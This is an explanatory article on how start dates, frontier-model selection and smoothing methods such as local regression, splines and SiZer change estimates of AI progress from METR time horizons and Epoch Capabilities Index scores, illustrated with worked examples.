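# How start dates and smoothing methods change estimates of AI progress

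## Capability trend curves and the choices behind them

A capability trend curve is a line or curve fitted to the test results of successive AI models, plotted by release date. Researchers use these curves to estimate how fast the best models are improving, look for changes of pace and project the trend forward. Much of this work uses two sets of results. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one index.

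The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on where the trend line starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, the length of task that the best models can handle has a doubling time of about seven months if the line starts in 2019 and a little over four months if it starts in 2023. Both lines use the same measurements for models from 2023 onward, so the difference comes entirely from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which only the longer line includes. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four.

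### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR first pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. The current set has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29% of the tasks lack usable human timings. For those, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

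The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Long tasks defeat models more often than short ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model.

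The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

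Horizon estimates for individual models are rough. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty at a factor of two in either direction, mostly because so few tasks cover such a wide range. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, had a horizon of 12 hours on the full task set but about 7 hours without the tasks METR had made public. Using other reasonable success curves reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 35%.

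The slope of the trend across many models is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If the tasks in the set are unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than the individual values for this reason. A recent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The choice between a 2019 start and a 2023 start therefore affects the estimated rate far more than errors in the human timings do.

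### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years. Before that nearly every model scores close to zero, and afterwards nearly every new model scores close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected result is

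$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models near that level. In an example from Epoch AI, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but as a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The fitting program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models and benchmarks connect them. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores in the informative range between 10% and 90%.

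The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the raw scale of the underlying research, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In a published table of ECI scores, that gap is 13.5 points. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing on its own, but the ratio of two slopes shows whether progress got faster. As a rough conversion, Epoch AI observed when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Old scores can also shift slightly when new results are added to the fit.

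METR and Epoch AI compute their scores without using release dates, so any trend in the scores is a finding rather than a product of the scoring method. Analysts use the dates only afterwards, when they fit a curve to the scores.

### The frontier series and its uneven dates

Most new models are not the best available when they are released. Some are designed to be small and cheap, and others come from companies that are catching up. To track how the best models are improving, analysts usually keep only the *frontier series*, the models that scored higher than every earlier release. In METR's first data set, 17 of 33 models counted as state of the art, as did 11 of 14 in Time Horizon 1.1.

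Applied to a table from Epoch AI that runs to September 2025, the procedure gives this series from GPT-4 onward:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.7 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.7 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.4 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 38 |
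| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.8 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 140.8 | 96 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 144.3 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June 2025 | 146.2 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 63 |

Some of these places were decided by small margins. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 140.5 and missed the series by about a third of a point, so a routine refit could reverse the result. The rule also favours lucky measurements, because a model that scores too high by chance enters the series and then keeps out later models that were better.

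The dates are uneven partly because companies release models when they are ready, and partly because some models are not tested. Epoch AI's table covers only models with a score on at least one of three mathematics benchmarks, so a fuller table might show a new record in the long gap after GPT-4. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases. In 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon.

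An ordinary fit gives each model equal weight, regardless of how far apart the models are in time. Four of the ten records above fall within 112 days in the first half of 2024, about an eighth of the whole period. GPT-4 came 352 days before the first of these four, with no records in between. That short stretch of 2024 therefore contributes four points to the fit, while any error in GPT-4's score has no nearby points to offset it.

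### From a slope to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend by ordinary least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. They fitted the logarithm of the horizon, because steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Let $t_i$ be the release date of model $i$ in months, and let $y_i$ be its horizon in doublings, that is, the base-2 logarithm. With $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ for the averages, the slope is

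$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

If $b$ is the number of doublings per month, the doubling time is $d = 1/b$ months, and the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year. A doubling time of 7 months gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 4 months gives 8 times.

Forecasts depend much more on this slope than on the height of the line. Kwa and colleagues calculated the effect of each for the model o1, using a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. On that trend, models reach tasks of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if all the true horizons were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

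### A series that changes pace

An invented example with five models shows how the start date affects a trend estimate. The models appear at months 0, 12, 24, 30 and 36, and each has twice the time horizon of the one before. If the first horizon is one minute, the last is 16 minutes. The horizon doubles every 12 months until month 24 and every 6 months after that, with no noise in the data.

The average date is month 20.4 and the average horizon is 2 doublings. In the slope formula the top line comes to 90.0 and the bottom line to 835.2, so the slope is 0.108 doublings a month. Later starts give steeper lines:

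| Start date | Points | Slope (doublings a month) | Doubling time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 5 | 0.108 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Month 12 | 4 | 0.124 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Month 24 | 3 | 0.167 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

All three fits are calculated correctly from perfect data, but the series never had a doubling time of 9.3 months. That figure is a blend of 12 and 6 months, and the mix depends on where the data points lie.

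How strongly one point pulls on the line depends on its *leverage*:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_i - \bar t)^2}{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points. If the score of model $i$ rises by one unit, the fitted line at that model's date rises by $\ell_i$ units. The first of the five points has a leverage of $1/5 + 20.4^2/835.2$, or about 0.70, while the point at month 24 has a leverage of only 0.22. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so the first point accounts for more than a third of the total. Scores do not appear in the formula. A model has high leverage because its date is far from the average, which is often true of the oldest models in a series.

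Suppose the first measured horizon is off by a factor of two, METR's usual margin. If the true value is twice as long, the doubling time for the whole series rises from 9.3 months to 12.0; if it is half as long, it falls to 7.6. The same two errors at month 24 would change the doubling time only to between 8.9 and 9.7 months.

The oldest models in METR's data were also awkward to test. GPT-2 could not run in the software that lets a model act as an agent, so Kwa and colleagues entered zeros for it on all the longer tasks. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested a substitute that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. They found that leaving out the zeros for GPT-2 made a negligible difference. But GPT-2 stays in the fit because of its results on short tasks, and its early date gives it just as much leverage over the trend line.

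### Early starts and late starts

An early start date includes more points, which makes the trend line less sensitive to measurement error. But if the pace has changed, the line averages earlier rates with the current one, so the estimate lags behind the current rate. A late start date removes most of that lag but leaves few points to average out errors. In the earlier five-point series, lowering the horizon at month 24 by half a doubling, an error of about 30%, changes the doubling time fitted to all five points only from 9.3 to 9.5 months. The same error changes the doubling time fitted from month 24 onward from 6.0 to 4.8 months.

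Estimates for short periods vary like this in practice. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

Analysts who use a late start date may also be choosing it for the result it gives, perhaps without realizing it. Anyone who has already seen the chart can get a steeper line by starting just after a burst of releases or at a model that scored unusually low. This risk is smaller when the analyst has a reason for the date that does not come from the scores, or publishes results for several dates side by side, as METR does.

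The same problem arises when analysts report an *acceleration factor*, the recent slope divided by the slope over an earlier *baseline period*. In the invented series, the last year's slope is 2.0 times that of the first two years, but only 1.5 times that of the line through all five points. Including the fast period in the baseline makes the speed-up look smaller.

### Other choices in a fit

Besides the start date, the analyst chooses whether to include only frontier models or every release, and one company's models or everyone's. The analyst also chooses the vertical scale. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in horizon has the same height, whether or not it is equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing a curved relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks,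 so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered most of that 2-to-30-minute range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached 39. Some of the doublings in those years therefore probably represent less real improvement than the chart suggests.

Analysts also choose the shape of the curve. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, while other formulas let growth speed up or level off. These different shapes can fit past data almost equally well but give different forecasts. An analyst who does not want to choose a formula can use a *smoother*, which draws a flexible curve through noisy points, but must then decide how flexible it should be.

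The last choice is the *breakpoint*, a date at which the fitted line may change slope. With a break at month 24, a two-piece line through the five points recovers the true doubling times of 12 months before the break and 6 months after. With a break at month 12, the best-fitting pair of joined lines has doubling times of 14.5 months before and 8.1 months after. This second fit still shows a speed-up, but it dates the change a year early and makes the current pace look a quarter slower than it is.

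## How local regression estimates a rate from unevenly spaced results

Local regression, usually called LOESS, fits a small trend line around each date instead of one line through the whole series, so the estimated rate can change over time without the analyst having to name a breakpoint. Statisticians have used local fits to smooth evenly spaced series for most of a century, but AI release dates are far from evenly spaced. *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots* (Cleveland, 1979) extended the idea to points at any spacing, and *Locally Weighted Regression* (Cleveland and Devlin, 1988) later named the method loess.

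### The procedure

To estimate the level and the rate at a date $t_0$, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose how far the window reaches on each side of $t_0$. This distance is the bandwidth, $h$. The analyst can fix it in months or set it through a span $f$, a share of the data. With $n$ points and a span $f$, $h$ is the distance from $t_0$ to the $r$-th nearest point, where $r$ is $fn$ rounded to a whole number.
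2. Give each point inside the window a *tricube* weight, which depends on its distance from $t_0$ as a share of the bandwidth. Points outside the window get no weight.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted points by least squares.
4. Read off the height of the line at $t_0$ as the level and its steepness as the slope.
5. Move to the next date and start again.

In symbols, with $t_i$ for the date of model $i$ and $y_i$ for its score, the weights are

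$$w_i = (1 - |u_i|^3)^3, \qquad u_i = \frac{t_i - t_0}{h}, \qquad |u_i| < 1$$

and the fit finds the level $a$ and slope $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \, [\, y_i - a - b(t_i - t_0) \,]^2$$

The tricube weight stays close to 1 near the centre and then drops quickly. It is 0.98 at a fifth of the bandwidth, 0.82 at two fifths, 0.48 at three fifths and 0.12 at four fifths. The weight falls smoothly to zero, so the curve does not jump when the window moves and a point drops out.

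Cleveland added an optional step to reduce the influence of outliers. After a first fit, the analyst finds the median size of the residuals (the gaps between the points and the curve), reduces the weight of points with large residuals and refits the curve. Points more than six times that median from the curve get no weight. In measurements of 30 rubber specimens, one outlier badly distorted the ordinary curve, but the robust curve from this method looked adequate. The step is risky for capability data because the first model in a period of faster progress can look like an outlier until others follow it.

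The analyst can also fit a parabola in each window instead of a line. Cleveland recommended lines for nearly all uses, but Cleveland and Devlin preferred parabolas where the curve has strong peaks and troughs. When they mapped velocities across a galaxy, local lines could follow the pattern only with a span of about 0.1, and the result was very noisy. A local average is the simplest option but a poor choice, because a local line generally has less bias and the same variance, according to *Asymptotic properties*, lecture notes that draw on Fan and Gijbels's 1996 textbook.

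### Local fits to the five-point series

In the invented five-point series, models appear at months 0, 12, 24, 30 and 36, and the true doubling time drops from 12 months to 6 at month 24.

A local line fitted at month 36 with a 15-month bandwidth gives the points at months 36, 30 and 24 weights of 1, 0.82 and 0.12. The two older points fall outside the window. The points inside it lie on a straight line, so the fit gives the true doubling time of 6.0 months. With a 30-month bandwidth, the window also includes month 12, again with a weight of 0.12, and the estimated doubling time rises to 6.8 months. Month 12 has little weight, but it has a lot of leverage because it is far from the other points.

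Moving the window along the series gives these doubling times, in months:

| Date | True value | 15-month bandwidth | 30-month bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 12 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Month 24 | 12 before, 6 after | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Month 30 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Month 36 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The wider window makes a sudden change look gradual. An analyst who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude both that progress sped up steadily for two years and that it was still speeding up at the end. Analysts cannot use LOESS to distinguish a sharp bend from a slow one that would fit inside a bandwidth.

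### What happens to the start date

With the 30-month bandwidth, dropping month 0 changes nothing at month 36, because that point was already outside the window. Dropping month 12 as well brings the doubling time back down to 6.0 months. With a fixed bandwidth, the start date matters only if it falls inside the window. METR's straight-line fits starting in 2019 and 2023 give different rates, but a local line at a date in 2026 with a two-year bandwidth would give the same rate for both starts. The analyst still has to decide how much of the past should count, but does so by choosing the bandwidth.

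A span sets the window as a fraction of all the points in the series, so old points affect an estimate even when they have no weight in it. With 30 points, a span of one half uses the 15 nearest neighbours. If the analyst chooses a later start date and drops the ten oldest points, the same span uses 10 neighbours, and the window narrows at every date, including the latest.

The five-point series shows how large this effect can be. With a span of 1, the window at month 36 extends back to the farthest point, month 0. The tricube weight is zero at the edge of the window, so month 0 has no direct influence, and the fit to the other four points gives a doubling time of 7.5 months. Deleting month 0 makes month 12 the farthest point, which shrinks the bandwidth from 36 months to 24 and reduces month 12's weight to zero. The doubling time falls to 6.0 months, so progress looks a quarter faster even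 though the deleted point had no weight.

### Why rates are noisier than levels

A smaller bandwidth follows the current rate more closely but leaves fewer points to average out errors. This costs the slope much more than the level. If a window contains about $nh$ points, averaging them gives a level whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/(nh)$. A slope is a difference between two such averages divided by the distance between them, which is itself proportional to $h$. Dividing by $h$ multiplies the variance by $1/h^2$. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, takes another difference and another division. Chaudhuri and Marron (2002), in *Curvature vs. Slope Inference for Features in Nonparametric Curve Estimates*, give the resulting rates for the slope and the curvature:

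| Quantity | Variance proportional to | Effect on the variance of halving the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Level | $1/(nh)$ | 2 times |
| Slope | $1/(nh^3)$ | 8 times |
| Curvature | $1/(nh^5)$ | 32 times |

The level of the fitted curve shows how good the best models are, its slope gives the doubling time, and its curvature indicates when progress sped up. The same data can therefore establish the level but provide almost no evidence about the curvature.

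These rates assume many evenly spread points. In the five-point series, halving the bandwidth from 30 months to 15 multiplies the variance of the latest slope by about 4, because the outer half of the wider window contains only one extra point. The loss of precision is still severe. Suppose that the measured horizon of the newest model is wrong by a factor of two, METR's usual margin:

| Fit at month 36 | No error | Newest horizon measured at half its true length | Newest horizon measured at twice its true length |
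|---|---|---|---|
| Local line, 15-month bandwidth | 6.0 | 25.3 | 3.4 |
| Local line, 30-month bandwidth | 6.8 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| Line through all five points | 9.3 | 11.2 | 7.9 |

The 15-month fit gives the exact rate when the data are perfect, but even this error makes it close to useless. The error barely changes the line through all five points, but that line gives the wrong rate with or without it. The 30-month fit is a reasonable compromise here, although a range from 4.8 to 11.8 months would cover most positions in the current debate about the pace of AI progress.

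### The end-point problem

Local regression works worst at the latest date, which is the one people care about most. In the middle of a series, the window has points on both sides of the date, but at the end it has points on only one side, so about half as many points cover half the distance. If the points are evenly spaced and equally weighted, the variance of the slope is eight times as large at the end as in the middle.

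When the rate is changing, the estimate at the newest date also lags, because a line fitted to past points gives roughly the rate in the middle of those points. With tricube weights, evenly spread points and a steadily changing rate, the slope at the newest date is the rate that held about 0.36 of a bandwidth earlier, which is more than four months for a one-year bandwidth. In the middle of a series, the points on the two sides cancel this error out.

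A local parabola removes most of the lag, but at the end of the series it multiplies the variance of the slope by a further factor of 16. *Estimates of derivatives of (log) densities and related objects* (2020) derives the same two factors, 8 and 16, for the closely related problem of estimating the slope of the logarithm of a probability density. In the five-point series, a parabola at month 36 with a 30-month bandwidth overshoots and gives a doubling time of 5.0 months. With a 15-month bandwidth, the parabola passes exactly through the last three points. If the newest horizon were measured at half its true length, that parabola would show AI time horizons shrinking.

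Real scores show how much an end-point estimate can change. Epoch AI published ECI scores as they stood on 1 September 2026. From GPT-4 onward, they contain 18 record-setting models, the last of them Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A local line with a one-year bandwidth gives these slopes, in ECI points per year, first from the records up to the date in question and then from all 18:

| Date | Newest record at that date | Slope from records up to that date | Slope from all records |
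|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 22.8 | 17.3 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 9.8 | 14.2 |

On these figures, an analyst in October 2025 would have estimated that progress had fallen to less than half its pace of the previous December. With the later records included, the fall is less than a fifth. Both columns use the same scores, so the whole revision comes from adding data after each date. The initial December estimate was too high because o1 came just after a jump. The initial October estimate was too low because GPT-5 Pro had beaten GPT-5 by only 0.3 points.

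Economists met this problem earlier when estimating the output gap, the difference between a country's actual output and its smoothed trend. Central banks want to know the current gap, which is at the end of the series. In 2002 Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden found that later revisions to estimates of the US gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the unreliability of the estimated trend at the end of the sample, and only a minor part came from revised government statistics.

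The latest slope in the ECI series is similarly uncertain. At Claude Fable 5's release, it is 17.0 points a year with a six-month bandwidth, 17.7 with a one-year bandwidth and 14.6 with a two-year bandwidth. If Claude Fable 5's score were one ECI point lower, the six-month figure would fall by 3.2 points a year, the one-year figure by 1.2 and the two-year figure by 0.4. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that score extends about 3 points in each direction, so the six-month figure is nearly useless by itself.

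Analysts looking for a breakpoint can exclude dates near the ends of the data. When Epoch AI searched for one in an earlier version of the index, it considered only dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A search restricted in this way cannot detect a very recent change.

### Clusters and gaps

The gaps between consecutive records in the same set of 18 range from 16 to 352 days. A fixed bandwidth works poorly with such uneven spacing. On 1 September 2023, a window of six months each way contains only two records, GPT-4 near one edge and Claude 3 Opus near the other. Both have tiny weights, but a line can fit two points perfectly whatever their weights, so the curve would show a slope of 0.3 points a year based on those two records alone. A window of five months each way contains no records, so it gives no estimate.

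A span avoids empty windows by widening them where data are scarce. With a span of one third, each window reaches to the sixth-nearest record, which is 203 days away at Claude Fable 5 and 548 days away at GPT-4. But this gives the curve a different resolution at different dates. A three-month burst of progress could show up in 2026, while the wider window would smooth out a burst of the same size in 2023. Part of any apparent change in how steady progress is may therefore reflect how often companies release models.

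A window with many points can still give an imprecise slope if the points are close together in time, as they are in a narrow window around the records from the first half of 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5, with a 90% interval from 122.1 to 128.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 by convention. Across that interval, the slope between the two models ranges from 4 to 26 points a year.

*Finite-Sample Variance of Local Polynomials* (1996) identifies sparse stretches as the main problem, especially when the few points there lie close together or mostly to one side. It proposes widening the bandwidth in those stretches or using ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep a poorly determined slope from varying too much. The penalty needs care when applied to a capability trend, because it pulls uncertain slopes towards zero and so biases estimates towards slow progress where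 data are sparse.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Cleveland suggested a span between 0.2 and 0.8, starting at 0.5, when the curve only has to help people see a pattern in a plot. Readers of the plot can correct for a poor choice by eye. Cleveland asked for more care when the fitted values might circulate without the plot, as a published doubling time does. The suggested range is also very wide for a short series. With 18 records, it runs from 4 to 14 neighbours, which gives a bandwidth of four months to two years at the latest record.

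The standard way to narrow the range is *cross-validation*. For each candidate span, the analyst leaves out one point, predicts it from the others, records the error and repeats this for every point. The analyst then chooses the span with the smallest total squared error. Cleveland used this method to relate two blood tests in 158 lead workers and chose a span of 0.49, which means each estimate uses about 77 neighbours.

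Cross-validation is probably less reliable for capability series because they have far fewer points. With a 15-month bandwidth, it cannot be applied to month 0 of the five-point series, because only one other point falls within the window. Cross-validation also assumes that errors are independent, but some results come from closely related models from one company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If GPT-5 Pro is left out, its result can be predicted very well from GPT-5's, which makes narrow windows look better than they are.

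Cross-validation also favors bandwidths that predict the level well. The best bandwidth for the slope is normally wider, because slope estimates lose precision faster as the window narrows. In the simulations in *Local Polynomial Regression Based on Functional Data* (2011), cross-validated bandwidths generally gave satisfactory slopes too. But those simulations used many curves of the same kind, whereas we have only one curve for AI progress.

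Cleveland and Devlin warned against automatically choosing the span with the lowest estimated error. They proposed plotting the estimated error against the flexibility of the curve, and noted that the error is often nearly flat around its minimum. In a later analysis of the rubber data, spans from 0.3 to 0.5 did about equally well, and they chose 0.5 because the sample was small and they wanted low variance. When several spans fit the scores equally well but imply different rates, the result is best reported as a range of rates, which an analyst can show by publishing the latest slope for a series of spans.

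### Splines, Gaussian processes and the running maximum

A *penalised spline* is a single flexible curve $g(t)$ for the whole period. It minimises

$$\sum_i [\,y_i - g(t_i)\,]^2 + \lambda \int g''(t)^2 \, dt$$

The first part measures how far the curve is from the points, and the second measures how much it bends. The penalty $\lambda$ controls how smooth the curve is, as the bandwidth does in local regression. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the curve passes through every point, and in the five-point series its slope at month 36 gives a doubling time of 6.1 months. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the curve becomes the ordinary straight line, which gives a doubling time of 9.3 months. A spline has no window, so every old point keeps some influence on the latest slope. That influence is slight when $\lambda$ is small and grows as $\lambda$ increases, so the start date matters most for the smoothest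 curves.

A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown curve as random and assumes that its values at two dates are strongly correlated if the dates are close. The analyst chooses or estimates a length scale, the time over which this correlation fades, which works much like a bandwidth. The method gives a probability range for the level and slope at every date, and the range widens in gaps and at the end of the series. This is an advantage over a bare LOESS curve when release dates are irregular. However, where data run out, the estimate drifts back towards the average trend the analyst assumed. If that trend is a constant, the forecast will show progress stopping. If it is a straight line fitted to all the data, the estimate will again depend on the start date.

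The *running maximum*, the highest score so far, is a filter, though analysts often plot it as if it were a smoothed curve. It is flat between records and jumps at each one, so its slope doesn't give a rate of progress. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI used the running maximum to reduce 149 models to 17 frontier points, then fitted straight lines to those points.

A frontier series has an end-point problem of its own. It always ends on a record, so a smoother fitted only to the records can't account for the time since the last one. Claude Fable 5 set the last record on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it when Epoch AI took its data 12 weeks later. By late August, the straight line that Epoch AI had fitted to the recent records had reached 165 points, while the best score was still 162.5. That score was just inside the 90% prediction interval, whose lower end was about 161.7, so the gap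 is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Testing a bend at many bandwidths

*SiZer for exploration of structures in curves* (Chaudhuri and Marron, 1999) proposed looking at all bandwidths together, since no single one is right. SiZer stands for the *significant zero crossings* of a curve's slope. The method draws a map with dates along the horizontal axis and bandwidths up the vertical one. At each point on the map, it fits a local line and computes a confidence interval for its slope. The point is blue if the whole interval is above zero, red if it is below, purple if the interval includes zero and grey if there are too few results nearby to judge. A feature that keeps its colour over many bandwidths is more believable than one that appears at only one.

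This original map is almost useless for capability trends, because the best score keeps rising and the map would be blue nearly everywhere, whether or not progress had sped up. Chaudhuri and Marron's 2002 version tests the curvature instead, by fitting a local parabola at each spot. Orange means the curve is bending upwards, cyan means it is bending downwards, and green means the data show no clear bend. A speed-up in AI progress would appear as an orange patch.

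They demonstrated the difference with 200 simulated points from a wave added to a steeply rising line. The slope map showed only a general rise, while the curvature map showed every arch of the wave. They also analysed the halfway times of 1,056 marathon runners in Raleigh, North Carolina, where officials were thought to have mistakenly sent a leading group down a shorter route. The slope map showed one ordinary hump in these times, but the curvature map showed a significant shoulder at about 103 minutes. They took this as confirmation that some runners had gained an unfair advantage.

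Those examples had hundreds of points or more, while capability series have a few dozen at best. Chaudhuri and Marron showed that below a certain bandwidth, the variance is too large for anything to reach significance. As the number of points $n$ grows, that minimum bandwidth shrinks slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for slopes and $n^{-1/5}$ for curvature. Ten times as many models over the same period would reduce it by about 54% for slopes and 37% for curvature. A change of pace that lasts only a few months may therefore stay undetectable for years, whichever smoother the analyst chooses.

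## METR's doubling time and the first year counted

METR fits a single straight line to its time horizons, so the oldest models in the fit still affect the estimated rate long after better ones arrive. Since March 2025, it has published doubling times from about three months to about seven. Most of that variation comes from changing the first year in the fit, and the rest comes from new tasks and corrected measurements. METR has released enough detail to separate the effect of the first year from that of the other changes.

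### The seven-month estimate and its checks

Kwa and colleagues released their paper in March 2025 and later revised it to include o3, which OpenAI released that April. In the revised version, the best models' time horizon grows from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. The fitted line has a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

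The interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new data sets at random from the existing one. Each draw picks groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then individual attempts at those tasks. Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 draws, recalculating every model's horizon and fitting a new line each time. The interval reflects how much the slope varied.

Other changes in method barely affected the estimate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizons four to six times shorter but gave a doubling time of 204 days. Changing the task weights or using weighted least squares also made little difference. Models did worse on messier tasks, such as those where the environment changes while the model works, but improved on them at a similar pace.

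These checks do little to show whether the estimate matches the current rate. The bootstrap varies the tasks and attempts but keeps the same models and release dates, so all 10,000 lines start with GPT-2. An easy or hard draw of tasks mostly moves the whole line up or down, and if progress sped up in 2024, every line averages the slow years with the fast ones. Using more draws or tasks would only give a more precise estimate of that average.

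The invented five-point series shows how far off such an interval can be. The line through all five points gives a doubling time of 9.3 months, but the true current doubling time is 6 months. If each horizon has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or about 40%, the 95% interval runs from 7.1 to 13.5 months, which excludes the true current value. An analyst who perturbed the scores 10,000 times would get 6 months or less about three times.

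The paper did contain two hints of a faster recent pace. The horizon of o3 was well above the long-run line (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues said this might mean that the trend in 2024 and early 2025 was faster. They also ran a check without the 66 shortest tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds and which METR had created to measure pre-2023 models. In that check, the horizon grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than it had over the whole period, a doubling time of about 173 days. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the two trends agreed, which is reasonable because 173 days is inside their interval. But the check changed both the tasks and the start date, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

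Starting the fit later also brings forecasts forward. The eight doublings from o1's horizon to tasks of one working month take 4.5 years at 207 days each, but 3.1 years at the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models. A line fitted only to recent models also ends at a longer time horizon, which brings the date closer still. When METR announced the paper, it reported that fitting only 2024 and 2025 data brought the forecast for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years. The paper's forecast for those tasks spanned three years, from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

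### Two ways to start in 2024

"Since 2024" can include or exclude 2024 itself, and over a short window that choice can change the estimated doubling time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

The 2024 doubling time depends on which model is used as the starting point. In METR's original measurements, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, GPT-4o reached 9.2 minutes in May 2024, and o1 reached 39 minutes that December. A line from the November GPT-4 to o1 gives a doubling time of 185 days, the same as ryan_greenblatt's figure, while a line from GPT-4o to o1 gives 105 days. Either line could reasonably be labelled "2024", but only the first includes the six months between GPT-4 and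 GPT-4o, when the horizon barely grew.

METR's fits that start in 2024 leave out the version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. A New Year cut-off can bias a fit if it falls during a lull in progress, because the fit then begins near the end of the lull and counts only the recovery.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the hybrid trend

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some scoring programs had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only 5 of them. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

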